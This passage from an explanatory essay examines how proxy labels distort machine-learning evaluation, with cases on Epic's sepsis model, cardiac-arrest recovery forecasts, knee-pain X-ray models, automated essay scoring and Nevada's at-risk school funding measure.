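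Doctors were already treating most of the 843 patients. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so there were about 38 hospital stays with an alert for each patient whom an alert might have helped.

Epic disputed the study. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. It also said the model's purpose was to find patients like the 183, whom doctors might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 67 per cent of the cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which covers every possible threshold.

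The different labels better explain the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about the definition and timing of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues mention another hospital study of the same model that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83. That study had different patients as well as a different label, so the comparison cannot isolate the label's effect.

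### Scoring only the predictions that came before treatment

Even an AUC of 0.63 may have overstated the model's performance because of a problem researchers call label leakage. A doctor might notice a fever, suspect sepsis and order a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders enter the records and the model's score rises. An hour later, a laboratory result completes the official definition of sepsis. An evaluation that counts every score before that moment will record a correct early prediction, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

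Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much it mattered, using 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician had recognised possible sepsis. (High lactate can indicate that organs are short of oxygen.) In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers took the model's highest score for each stay up to a cut-off time, and compared three cut-offs.

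| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model was no better than guessing when a warning would have been most useful. Of the separate orders, blood cultures affected the AUC most. When Kamran and colleagues removed only the predictions that followed a culture order, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, while doing the same for fluids lowered it only to 0.61. Doctors often order a culture because they strongly suspect sepsis, whereas only 29 per cent of the sepsis patients had any order for fluids.

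Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that some of the data used by the model probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". But an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information, which might make any model perform worse. The typical patient had 79 laboratory and medication orders on record when they met the sepsis criteria, but only 22 when treatment began.

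To separate the two explanations, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders that could reflect doctors' suspicions. Its AUC still fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model. This suggests that more than half of the fall in Epic's AUC came from having to predict earlier with less data. The rest is consistent with Epic's model relying on doctors' orders. This split is only a rough estimate because the two models also differ in other ways.

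Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model within different hospital routines and published evidence that it helped patients. The evidence on outcomes is mixed. The company has said that MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, gave antibiotics to emergency patients with sepsis almost an hour faster with the model, while Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. The hospital study with the AUC of 0.83 reported 44 per cent lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis after the alerts began. But it identified sepsis patients by billing codes, so if the alerts led doctors to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if the alerts had prevented no deaths.

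### The second version of Epic's model

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021 and released it in August 2022 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). The company replaced its old label with Sepsis-3, on the advice of doctors from several large health organisations. It also replaced the regression with a collection of decision trees that each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

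In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 visits and admissions at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old version's was between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. They also repeated the test that had revealed the old version's weakness, using only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The new version's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90, so it can identify many patients with sepsis before their doctors place any of these orders.

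False alarms are still common. At a threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients who triggered an alert went on to meet the sepsis definition. When individual alerts are counted over the following 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each true case. The test also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count result, because Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

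The Sepsis-3 label still depends on treatment because, as Wong, Currey and colleagues point out, it covers only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, the patient counts as not having it, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. The alerts were also live during the study. An alert could have prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, two of the label's requirements, and so become more likely to count as correct. The researchers found no significant change in the share of patients with sepsis after each hospital switched versions, so the switch probably had no large effect on that share. But the old version had been raising alerts before the switch, so the comparison cannot show how patients would have been labelled without any alerts.

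### One set of scores, three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues trained the new version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, using Sepsis-3 as the label and data from about 250,000 visits. They then ran it there on 198,494 visits in 2024 without sending alerts or showing clinicians the scores, and compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis.

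| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| Median time from arrival to start of sepsis | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The last row summarises how often alerts are correct across thresholds, and higher is better. The AUC is highest for SEP-1, even though the researchers trained the model on Sepsis-3, but alerts are most often correct for Sepsis-3. Alerts do better there partly because more than twice as many visits count as sepsis under that definition. A hospital could not say how good the model is without first deciding which patients it wants to find.

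The choice of label also matters during development. *MGP-AttTCN* (2019) compared several models on two ways of labelling sepsis in intensive care. The labels closer to real practice were harder to predict, and the paper concludes that earlier research had probably made the task look much easier than it is.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test that left out predictions made after treatment orders. They report no significant loss of performance for any of the three definitions, in contrast to the old version. But for Sepsis-3, they had set the start of sepsis at the earliest culture or antibiotic, so nearly all the predictions in the main analysis already came before those events, and removing the rest could hardly change the result. Leaving out predictions made after the first lactate order is more informative, because a doctor may order lactate well before a culture. This lowered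 the AUC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. At the four health systems in the other study, the same restriction never lowered it by more than about 0.02. The new version is clearly better than the old one, but how much it still depends on doctors' suspicions seems to vary between hospitals.

### Life support and the missing outcomes

A hospital can improve a sepsis label by having doctors reread the records of untreated patients, but after a cardiac arrest, an outcome can be missing permanently. Over 150,000 Americans a year enter hospital after their heart has been restarted, many of them in a coma. They may take several days to wake, and some never can because their brain injuries are too severe. Most families continue life support if doctors think the patient has a good chance, but withdraw it if doctors see no chance. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether they would have woken.

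Doctors sometimes get this wrong, so a reliable forecast could save lives. It would have to estimate whether a patient would recover if treatment continued, but the records show that outcome only for patients whose treatment did continue. The labels are therefore selective, as they were in the nH Predict appeals and would be in a hospital that tests for celiac disease only when a patient looks sick.

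Let Y = 1 if the patient would recover with continued treatment, and D = 1 if treatment does continue. Doctors need P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of recovery for a patient with features X. If developers train a model only on patients with known outcomes, it estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1). The two are equal if, among patients with the same features, the decision to continue is unrelated to their prospects. But doctors and families base the decision on those prospects, and they know things that the database does not contain, so the estimate will usually be too high.

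Developers often count every patient whose life support was withdrawn as someone who could not have recovered. The model then estimates P(Y = 1 and D = 1 | X), the chance that a patient both kept life support and recovered. This cannot be higher than the true chance of recovery, and it is lower whenever doctors withdraw life support from anyone who would have recovered.

Suppose 100 patients have the same poor test result, and 20 of them would wake if treatment continued. Doctors continue treatment only for the ten who look most promising, and four of them wake. A model trained on those ten would estimate the chance of recovery at 40 per cent, while a model that also counted the other 90 as unable to recover would estimate it at 4 per cent. The true figure is 20 per cent, but the records can't show this because treatment stopped for the other 90.

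The lower figure can then become self-fulfilling. Doctors who read a forecast of 4 per cent may withdraw treatment from 98 of the next 100 such patients. If one of the remaining two wakes, the new records show one recovery in 100, and a model retrained on them forecasts 1 per cent. If doctors trust this forecast and stop treating such patients altogether, none will recover, although 20 in every 100 still could if treated. The forecasts will also look more accurate after each retraining, because the patients with low scores do die. Sepsis alerts can create a similar loop when they prompt the orders that define sepsis, but the records then still contain at least some evidence about untreated patients.

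### Ten ways to fill in the missing outcomes

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied how much the method of handling these missing outcomes matters. They use the term label indeterminacy for cases where some labels are unknowable and every way of estimating them requires an arbitrary choice or an untestable assumption. Their data covered 2,676 cardiac arrest patients at one US academic hospital. The outcome was known for 1,026 of them, and the other 1,650 (62 per cent) had died after doctors withdrew life support.

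The researchers also had estimates from an international panel of 38 experts, who had reviewed patients who died this way and judged each patient's chance of recovery if life support had continued. At least three experts attended each session, heard the same summary of a case and entered their estimates independently. They chose from seven categories, ranging from no chance at all to more likely than not. The study used 1,428 patients with three estimates each.

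Schoeffer and colleagues trained ten models that differed in how they handled patients without a known outcome. The last column of the table shows how many of these patients had a predicted chance of recovery of 1 per cent or less under each model. Doctors often use this threshold when deciding whether to continue life support.

| Treatment of patients without a known outcome | AUC on known outcomes | Patients at or below 1% |
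|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to patients who resemble them | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Count them all as unable to recover | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use the three expert estimates separately | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Use the average expert estimate | 0.927 | 6.9% |
| Use the highest expert estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |
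| Use the experts only if all three are on the same side of 1% | 0.926 | 10.9% |
| Use the experts only if all three say 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |
| The same, with more weight for patients who resemble those without outcomes | 0.921 | 42.7% |

These models have almost identical AUCs on patients with known outcomes, so the usual test cannot distinguish them. For the other patients, the choice of model could determine whether treatment continues. If doctors followed the 1 per cent threshold, they would withdraw life support from about 860 of the 1,650 patients under the third method and about ten under the seventh.

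Giving more weight to patients who kept life support but resemble those who lost it is a standard correction for selective labels. A patient who had a one in ten chance of keeping it counts ten times, representing that patient and nine others who lost it. But this works only if every kind of patient has some chance of keeping life support, and doctors almost always withdraw it when certain signs are present. Copying the outcome of the most similar patient can fail for the same reason, since a patient with those signs may have no close match. Using the highest of the three expert estimates guards against excessive pessimism, but it means treating the most hopeful expert as always right.

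Suppose that one expert sees no chance that a patient will recover, another sees a trivial chance of up to 1 per cent, and a third sees a very small chance of up to 5 per cent. Schoeffer and colleagues converted each category to its upper limit, giving estimates of 0, 1 and 5 per cent. The label is then 2 per cent if we take the average, 5 per cent if we take the highest, and 0 if we assume that the doctors were right to withdraw treatment. Methods that require the experts to agree exclude the patient. Using upper limits also helps to explain why so few patients fell below the threshold when the models used averages, since a single estimate of 5 per cent can lift the average above 1 per cent.

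For 323 patients (19.6 per cent of those without a known outcome), at least one model predicted a chance of 1 per cent or less and at least one other predicted more than 10 per cent. The model that used the highest expert estimate predicted a chance of over 70 per cent for one patient, while the model that copied the most similar patient predicted less than 5 per cent. For a second patient, the same two models disagreed just as strongly in the opposite direction.

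The 19.6 per cent figure depends on which methods the researchers included, and adding more could only raise it. Many of the largest disagreements came from copying the most similar patient, a method a developer might reasonably reject. But models built with two very common methods, leaving the patients out and counting them all as unable to recover, also disagreed this sharply about 111 patients. The models also differed in how they ranked patients, not only in how high or low their predictions were overall. Each of 74 patients ranked in the bottom third for chance of recovery under one model and in the top third under another.

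### What agreement with the experts costs

Several colleagues of the same researchers continued this work with overlapping data. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients, 1,429 of whom had no usable outcome, including some who died of another cause, such as multiple organ failure, before they could have woken. The team tested each model separately on patients with and without usable outcomes. For those with usable outcomes, they calculated the AUC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 for no recovery), so lower is better. For the others, they measured how far the forecast was from the average expert estimate.

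| Training of the model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from the experts, other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Moderate weight on expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 percentage points |
| Strong weight on expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 percentage points |

The first model predicted much higher chances of recovery than the experts did because 68 per cent of the patients in its training data had recovered. The third model's forecasts were close to the experts' largely because it gave almost everyone a low chance, including many patients who did recover. Its Brier score was much worse than the 0.22 that would result from forecasting 68 per cent for every patient with a known outcome. The AUC did not reflect how high or low the forecasts were because it depends only on their order. Dividing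 every forecast by ten would leave the AUC unchanged but put many more patients below the 1 per cent threshold.

Shen and colleagues do not name a best model, and they treat the expert estimates as informed opinions about outcomes that nobody observed. The experts may be right that most of these patients had little chance, but they belong to the same profession as the doctors who withdrew life support. If both groups share a mistaken belief about which patients are hopeless, a model whose predictions match the experts' estimates will reproduce that mistake.

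## Expert gradings as labels for knee pain and for writing quality

Radiologists' grades and teachers' marks can also serve as labels, and a model trained on them may reproduce the experts' mistakes, as with the estimates for cardiac arrest patients. For knee pain, researchers could check the radiologists' grading standard by asking patients how much their knees hurt.

### The grade that radiologists give a knee

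In knee osteoarthritis, the cartilage and bone of the joint gradually break down. Radiologists usually judge the severity of the disease from an X-ray, using the Kellgren-Lawrence scale. Kellgren and Lawrence published the scale in 1957, after Kellgren had studied rheumatism among coal miners in north-west England.

| Grade | What the X-ray shows |
|---|---|
| 0 | No sign of the disease |
| 1 | Doubtful narrowing of the gap between the bones, possible bony spurs |
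| 2 | Definite spurs, possible narrowing |
| 3 | Moderate spurs, definite narrowing, some hardening of the bone |
| 4 | Large spurs, severe narrowing, marked hardening, deformed bone ends |

The grade influences treatment. Patients with higher grades are more likely to get surgery. *Classifications in Brief* (Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando, 2016) reports that some US insurers want to see the grade before approving a knee replacement.

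Two readers often disagree about the grade. In the studies that Kohn and colleagues review, agreement between readers ranged from 0.51 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. One study compared the grades with what surgeons saw through a camera inside the joint, and found a correlation of only 0.30 for the ordinary front view and 0.42 for a view with the knee bent. Researchers have also used at least five different descriptions of the scale. The scale has no grade for a knee that has lost cartilage without growing spurs, and it doesn't cover arthritis behind the kneecap.

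Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than White patients, even when their X-rays have the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may make the same damage hurt more, or the knees may be in worse condition than the grade indicates. The first explanation would favour psychological and social support, and the second would favour physiotherapy or surgery. Most earlier research pointed to causes outside the knee, because the gap in pain barely shrank when researchers compared patients with the same grade. But that conclusion follows only if the grade captures everything in the knee that can hurt, and Kellgren and Lawrence developed the grading system on White British patients.

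### Training on pain instead of the grade

Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption by changing the label in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. They used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a publicly funded study that repeatedly X-rayed people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about pain during activities such as fully straightening the knee. Their answers give a score from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean more pain. The data covered 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit.

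The researchers trained a neural network to predict the pain score from the X-ray alone. They began with a network that had already learned to recognise ordinary photographs and continued its training on 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients. For each one, training reduced the quantity

(Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²

Y is the reported pain, and Ŷ is the network's prediction of it. The Cⱼ are 19 features that radiologists had read from the same X-ray, including the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, and λ sets their weight. The network therefore learned partly from the radiologists' readings, which steered it towards medically meaningful patterns, but the researchers tuned it to predict pain as well as possible.

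They then tested it on 1,295 other patients. Black patients in this group had severe pain in 58 per cent of observations, compared with 38 per cent for all patients. To find out how much of the gap a measure of severity accounts for, the researchers fitted the equation

pain = a + b × group + c × severity

where b is the difference in pain that remains between the groups at equal severity. They did this once with the radiologists' grade as the severity and once with the network's prediction.

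| Patients compared | Gap in pain score | Gap at equal grade | Gap at equal network score | Accounted for by grade | Accounted for by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The network accounted for 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 3.2 to 11.8, because the grade accounted for so little of the gap.

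Finer grading alone does not explain the network's advantage. When the researchers sorted its predictions into five categories of the same sizes as the radiologists' five grades, the predictions still accounted for 4.5 times as much of the gap as the grades did, and they matched the grades for only 49 per cent of the knees.

Pierson and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict radiologists' grades, and it accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in them. The pain network accounted for only 16 per cent of the variation in pain, which makes it a poor guide to how much an individual patient hurts, though the grade itself accounted for only 10 per cent. The grade network therefore predicts its own label far better than the pain network does, but the grade leaves nearly all of the racial gap in pain unexplained.

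The result depended on the patients in the training data as well as on the label. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets accounted for 4.9 times as much on average.

The researchers simulated a rule that offers surgery for knees with both severe pain and severe disease. When they judged disease severity by the network's score instead of the grade, while keeping the number of knees classed as severe the same, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11 to 22 per cent. Surgeons also consider other things, such as how well the patient can walk, so the actual change could be smaller.

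### Reported pain as a target

The study's central inference, as stated in slides from the National Academies, is that if pain is predictable from an image of the knee, the pain is in the knee. The network's only input is the X-ray, so it cannot learn anything about a patient's pain that leaves no trace there. This matters because people differ in how they describe pain. *Ethnic differences in pain, function, and catastrophizing in South Florida adults* (Quintero, Jahn and colleagues, 2025) notes that ethnicity is associated with differences in both reporting pain and coping with it. If Black patients rated the same pain as more severe, this would widen the gap of 10.6 points, but the network could reproduce the increase only by recognising race, or something related to race, in the X-ray.

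An X-ray may reveal a patient's weight or race as well as the state of the joint, so Pierson and colleagues checked how strongly the network's score was related to pain among otherwise similar patients. Each additional point of predicted pain was associated with 0.94 more points of reported pain overall, 0.83 after adjustment for race, income and education, and 0.77 after a separate adjustment for factors such as age, weight and where the patient had joined the study. Most of the relationship remained after each adjustment, although the researchers could adjust only for what the study had recorded.

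Pierson and colleagues could not determine which features of the knee their network relied on. *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network can infer cartilage and meniscus damage from ordinary X-rays, though doctors normally need an MRI scan to see it. But among those of Pierson's patients who had also had MRI scans, radiologists' readings of this damage accounted for only 2 per cent of the racial gap, compared with 52 per cent for Pierson's network. Either that network detects something else that the grade misses, or the MRI readings are also incomplete.

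Like the sepsis labels, reported pain has the weakness that treatment can change it. Black patients in the study were about twice as likely as others to take opioids. If the drugs helped, these patients reported less knee pain than they would have without them.

Reported pain is a better target for some decisions than for others. Surgeons replace knees largely to relieve pain, so the patient's own report is close to what matters when deciding on surgery. It is still unknown whether surgery would help patients with a low grade and a high network score, since the study did not follow anyone whose treatment had depended on the score. A researcher testing whether a drug slows the loss of cartilage would do better with a measure of the joint itself.

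Few later models predict pain. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* reviews 33 studies published up to June 2026. Fourteen predicted damage visible on images, eight predicted surgery, nine combined several outcomes, and only two predicted worsening symptoms alone. The models that predicted surgery had the highest median AUC, 0.87, but the review warns that surgery also reflects patients' access to care. According to *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs for Five-Year Prediction*, software is increasingly replacing radiologists in assigning the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. If that software learned from radiologists' grades, it will tend to repeat their omissions.

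### How human marks become labels

Automated essay scoring dates from the 1960s, when Ellis Page built a program that predicted the marks human readers would give. Page knew that the program used proxies. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) recounts that he called the quality of interest a "trin" and coined the word "prox" for its measurable stand-in. For example, a computer of that time could not judge whether a student had chosen apt words, but it could count how many were uncommon.

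The e-rater program, from the testing organisation ETS, works in a similar way. It measures about a dozen features of an essay, such as grammatical errors, sentence variety and word length. A linear regression on essays marked by people gives each feature a weight, and the score for a new essay is the weighted sum of its features. The features are therefore proxies for aspects of good writing, and the label, which is the markers' score, is a proxy for the essay's overall quality.

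Large language models can mark an essay from written instructions without training on marked essays. Researchers then no longer need human marks as training labels, but they still use them to judge whether the model marks well, so what counts as a good score still depends on the markers' standard.

### What quadratic weighted kappa measures

Researchers most often report how closely a machine agrees with human markers as a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) gives the general formula as

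κ = 1 − Σ WᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ WᵢⱼEᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of essays that got mark i from one marker and mark j from the other. Eᵢⱼ is the share that would get this pair of marks if both markers assigned their usual mix of marks at random. The weight Wᵢⱼ is proportional to (i − j)², so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. A QWK of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

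Suppose a teacher gives four essays the marks 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a machine gives the same essays 3, 4, 5 and 6. The correlation is 1, because the machine ranks the essays as the teacher does. But every pair of marks differs by two points, so the average squared difference is 4. If we paired the marks at random, it would be 6.5. The QWK is therefore 1 − 4/6.5, or 0.38, which reflects the machine's higher marks as well as its ranking.

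On ASAP 2.0, a widely used collection of school essays, two human markers reached a QWK of 0.745. Language models sometimes agree with human markers this closely and sometimes not at all. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies and found values from 0.00 to 0.97. They did not calculate an average because the studies reported their results in different ways. On one set of university essays, *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found values between −0.04 and 0.02 for every model it tried. Agreement also depends on the model, the prompt and the institution, according to the full title of *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model* (2026). A model's close agreement with human markers on one set of essays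 is therefore weak evidence that it will agree with them on another.

Even high agreement shows only that the machine can reproduce the marks. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) ranks several scoring methods by their QWK and explicitly assumes that human grades are reliable ground truth. But it also reports that, for one essay question, the writers' demographics alone predicted the scores with 81 per cent accuracy, so a program that used only demographics would often agree with the markers without reading the essays.

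Length is a subtler example. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between human marks and word count on ASAP 2.0, so a formula that only counts words could account for about half of the variation in marks (0.71² ≈ 0.50). Long essays may deserve some of this advantage, because people who write well also tend to write more in a limited time. But if the markers reward length itself, a model trained on their marks will learn to do the same, and its QWK will be higher as a result. The language model tested on these essays was less sensitive to length than the human markers were, which would count against it in a comparison with their marks even if it was right.

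### High marks for nonsense

In 2014 Perelman and three students wrote a program called BABEL to show that an essay could have the right proxies without meaning anything. It takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical nonsense full of long, rare words. E-rater gave its top mark of 6 to one BABEL essay containing the claim that "theatre is the most fundamental analysis of human life".

Perelman submitted 38 such essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. None scored below 4, and 16 received a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit. Length raised scores because e-rater measured organisation and development by the number of parts in an essay and their average length.

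ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) then tested the program on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They generated 106,239 nonsense essays in response to 100 questions from high-stakes tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. The 2016 version, which had new features for coherence and grammar, gave somewhat lower scores on most of the tests, though still much higher than the essays deserved. The scores did not change on a task that asks test takers to compare two sources.

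The nonsense essays differed greatly from real ones on the features the program measured, and the two groups did not overlap at all in their use of rare vocabulary. But a weighted sum keeps increasing with the number of rare words, and the weights were fitted to human marks for essays whose writers usually understood the rare words they used. Because good writing and its proxies occurred together in the training data, the regression could not separate their effects.

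Cahill and colleagues used the same difference to build a detector. In a test on 41,260 essays, it separated nonsense from genuine essays without error. Among 434,656 essays from real tests, it flagged fewer than 100. Human markers had given nearly all of these the lowest mark or refused to score them. ETS could therefore send flagged essays to a person without troubling honest students.

Perelman objects that the detector is unnecessary because no student can run BABEL in an exam room. Students can, however, memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs, and the detector would probably miss essays that did this in moderation. How much this would raise their scores is uncertain. In an earlier ETS experiment, researchers replaced up to 5 per cent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80 to 90 per cent of the scores stayed the same. Perelman's essays went much further.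 Together, the results show that e-rater did not measure whether an essay made sense, but they do not show that many students got undeserved marks.

### Differences between student groups

If a machine gives one group of students lower marks than human markers do, either set of marks could be unfair to the group. ETS researchers found that e-rater's average marks were almost the same as human markers' averages for most groups taking the GRE. But test takers from mainland China got over half a point more from e-rater than from human markers on one of the two essays, while African Americans got less from e-rater.

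Perelman suggests that e-rater overlooks many mistakes with "a" and "the", which would help native speakers of Mandarin. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers saw no such difference for Taiwan, where people also speak Mandarin. ETS has suggested that the difference arises because coaching schools in mainland China teach students to memorise long passages. E-rater rewards polished passages even if they have little to do with the question, which a human reader may notice. For African Americans, Perelman points out that e-rater is good at detecting non-standard verb forms, which are common in their varieties of English.

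These differences did not harm the candidates because the GRE used e-rater only to check human marks, according to Ramineni and Williamson (2018) in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*. They also found that human markers seemed to apply conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. For example, a rule could cap the mark of any essay that misses the question, but in a weighted sum good grammar can make up for irrelevance.

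ETS researchers compared marks from GPT-4o, a language model behind ChatGPT, with human marks on more than 13,000 essays by American pupils in grades 8 to 12. The Hechinger Report writes that the model penalised Asian American pupils more than any other group. ETS made the comparison only for research and did not use the model's marks in its tests.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) looked at essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, that human markers had sorted into three bands. Within every band, an open-weight model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian ones. In the lowest band, it agreed with the human markers on 66 per cent of the East Asian group's essays but only 48 per cent of the European group's, and it placed nearly all the rest of the European group's essays one band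 higher. The paper suggests that the European group may have written better essays within each broad band, or that the model may be reacting to habits of style unrelated to quality. The researchers could not tell which, because they had only the three bands to compare against.

A model may also infer a writer's language background. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that when a language model correctly guessed a writer's first-language background, its marks differed more from human marks for non-native writers than for native ones.

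Machine and human marks can agree for every group of pupils and both still be unfair. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Wilson and Huang in which an automated system added no bias against pupils who were learning English, but reproduced the bias in the human marks. A test that only looks for gaps between machine and human marks would not have detected this bias.

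### Consistency as a defence

Defenders of automated scoring reply that human marking is itself unreliable and expensive. ETS reports that more than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012 and wrote over 1.3 million essays. It also lists errors that human markers make, such as being consistently severe or lenient. A fixed formula gives the same essay the same mark every time, regardless of who wrote it or how many essays came before it.

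There is also some statistical support for this defence. A regression trained on the marks of many people estimates the average mark for essays with given features, so one marker's severity and another's leniency tend to cancel out. A model can therefore agree with a human marker as well as a second human does, or better. But averaging does not remove errors that nearly all markers share, which might include overrating length or underrating unfamiliar dialects.

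E-rater is also easier to call consistent than a language model, which may give the same essay a different mark when asked again. In the study of university essays that reported QWKs near zero, each model marked every essay three times, and its three sets of marks mostly agreed only weakly.

### The patient's report and the missing second outcome

Pierson and colleagues could discover what the radiologists' grade omitted because their data contained a second outcome, pain reported by the patients, who knew it best. According to the slides from the National Academies, hospitals everywhere store X-rays with a radiologist's reading, but X-rays paired with patients' accounts of their pain are much harder to find. The researchers had this pairing only because the Osteoarthritis Initiative had asked every participant about their pain.

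Essay scoring usually has no equivalent to a patient's own report of pain. Writers are not authorities on how good their own essays are, and a second reader's mark is just another expert judgement. Later course grades come closest to an independent outcome. Perelman cites a study in which the classroom version of e-rater predicted these grades accurately for every group except African Americans. But teachers award the grades, partly for written work, so the grades may reflect the same preferences as the essay marks. Ramineni and Williamson tried to establish whether e-rater, the human markers or both were at fault for the differences between groups. They had to rely on statistical analysis and a further human review of the essays, and could only propose hypotheses.

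## On-time graduation as a measure of student need in Nevada

Graduation seems a more objective target than an essay mark because no reader has to judge it. Nevada uses forecasts of graduation to decide how much extra money its schools receive. Infinite Campus, which sells student-records software, calculates a "GRAD score" for each pupil from data such as grades and attendance, and the state pays extra for the pupils with the lowest scores. Nevada was the first state to use a machine learning measure of need in its funding formula, according to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation WestEd. Wisconsin also predicts which pupils will drop out, but uses the predictions to warn their schools.

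In fiscal 2025, Nevada paid a base amount of $9,414 per pupil and added 35 per cent, or $3,294, for each pupil who counted as at risk.

### From school lunches to a risk score

From July 2021 to July 2023, state law defined an at-risk pupil as one eligible for free or reduced-price school lunches, unless the State Board of Education chose another measure. Lunch eligibility is a common proxy for poverty, which is itself a proxy for needing help at school. But under a federal rule, every pupil in a school with enough poor pupils counts as eligible, including those from well-off families. The threshold was 40 per cent of a school's pupils until October 2023, when it fell to 25 per cent (Commission on School Funding, *At-Risk Definition History*, 2024). By the 2023/24 school year, 82 per cent of Nevada's pupils were eligible. The Commission on School Funding (2024), which advises the state on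 its formula, called the measure "overly broad".

Nevada's current definition of at-risk pupils dates from 2023. It covers the 20 percent of pupils with the greatest need for "additional services and assistance to graduate" (Nevada Legislature, 2026). The State Board decides how to measure this need and may consider poverty, the risk of dropping out and poor academic results. The construct is therefore this need, and the law does not require the state to measure it with the GRAD score or any algorithm.

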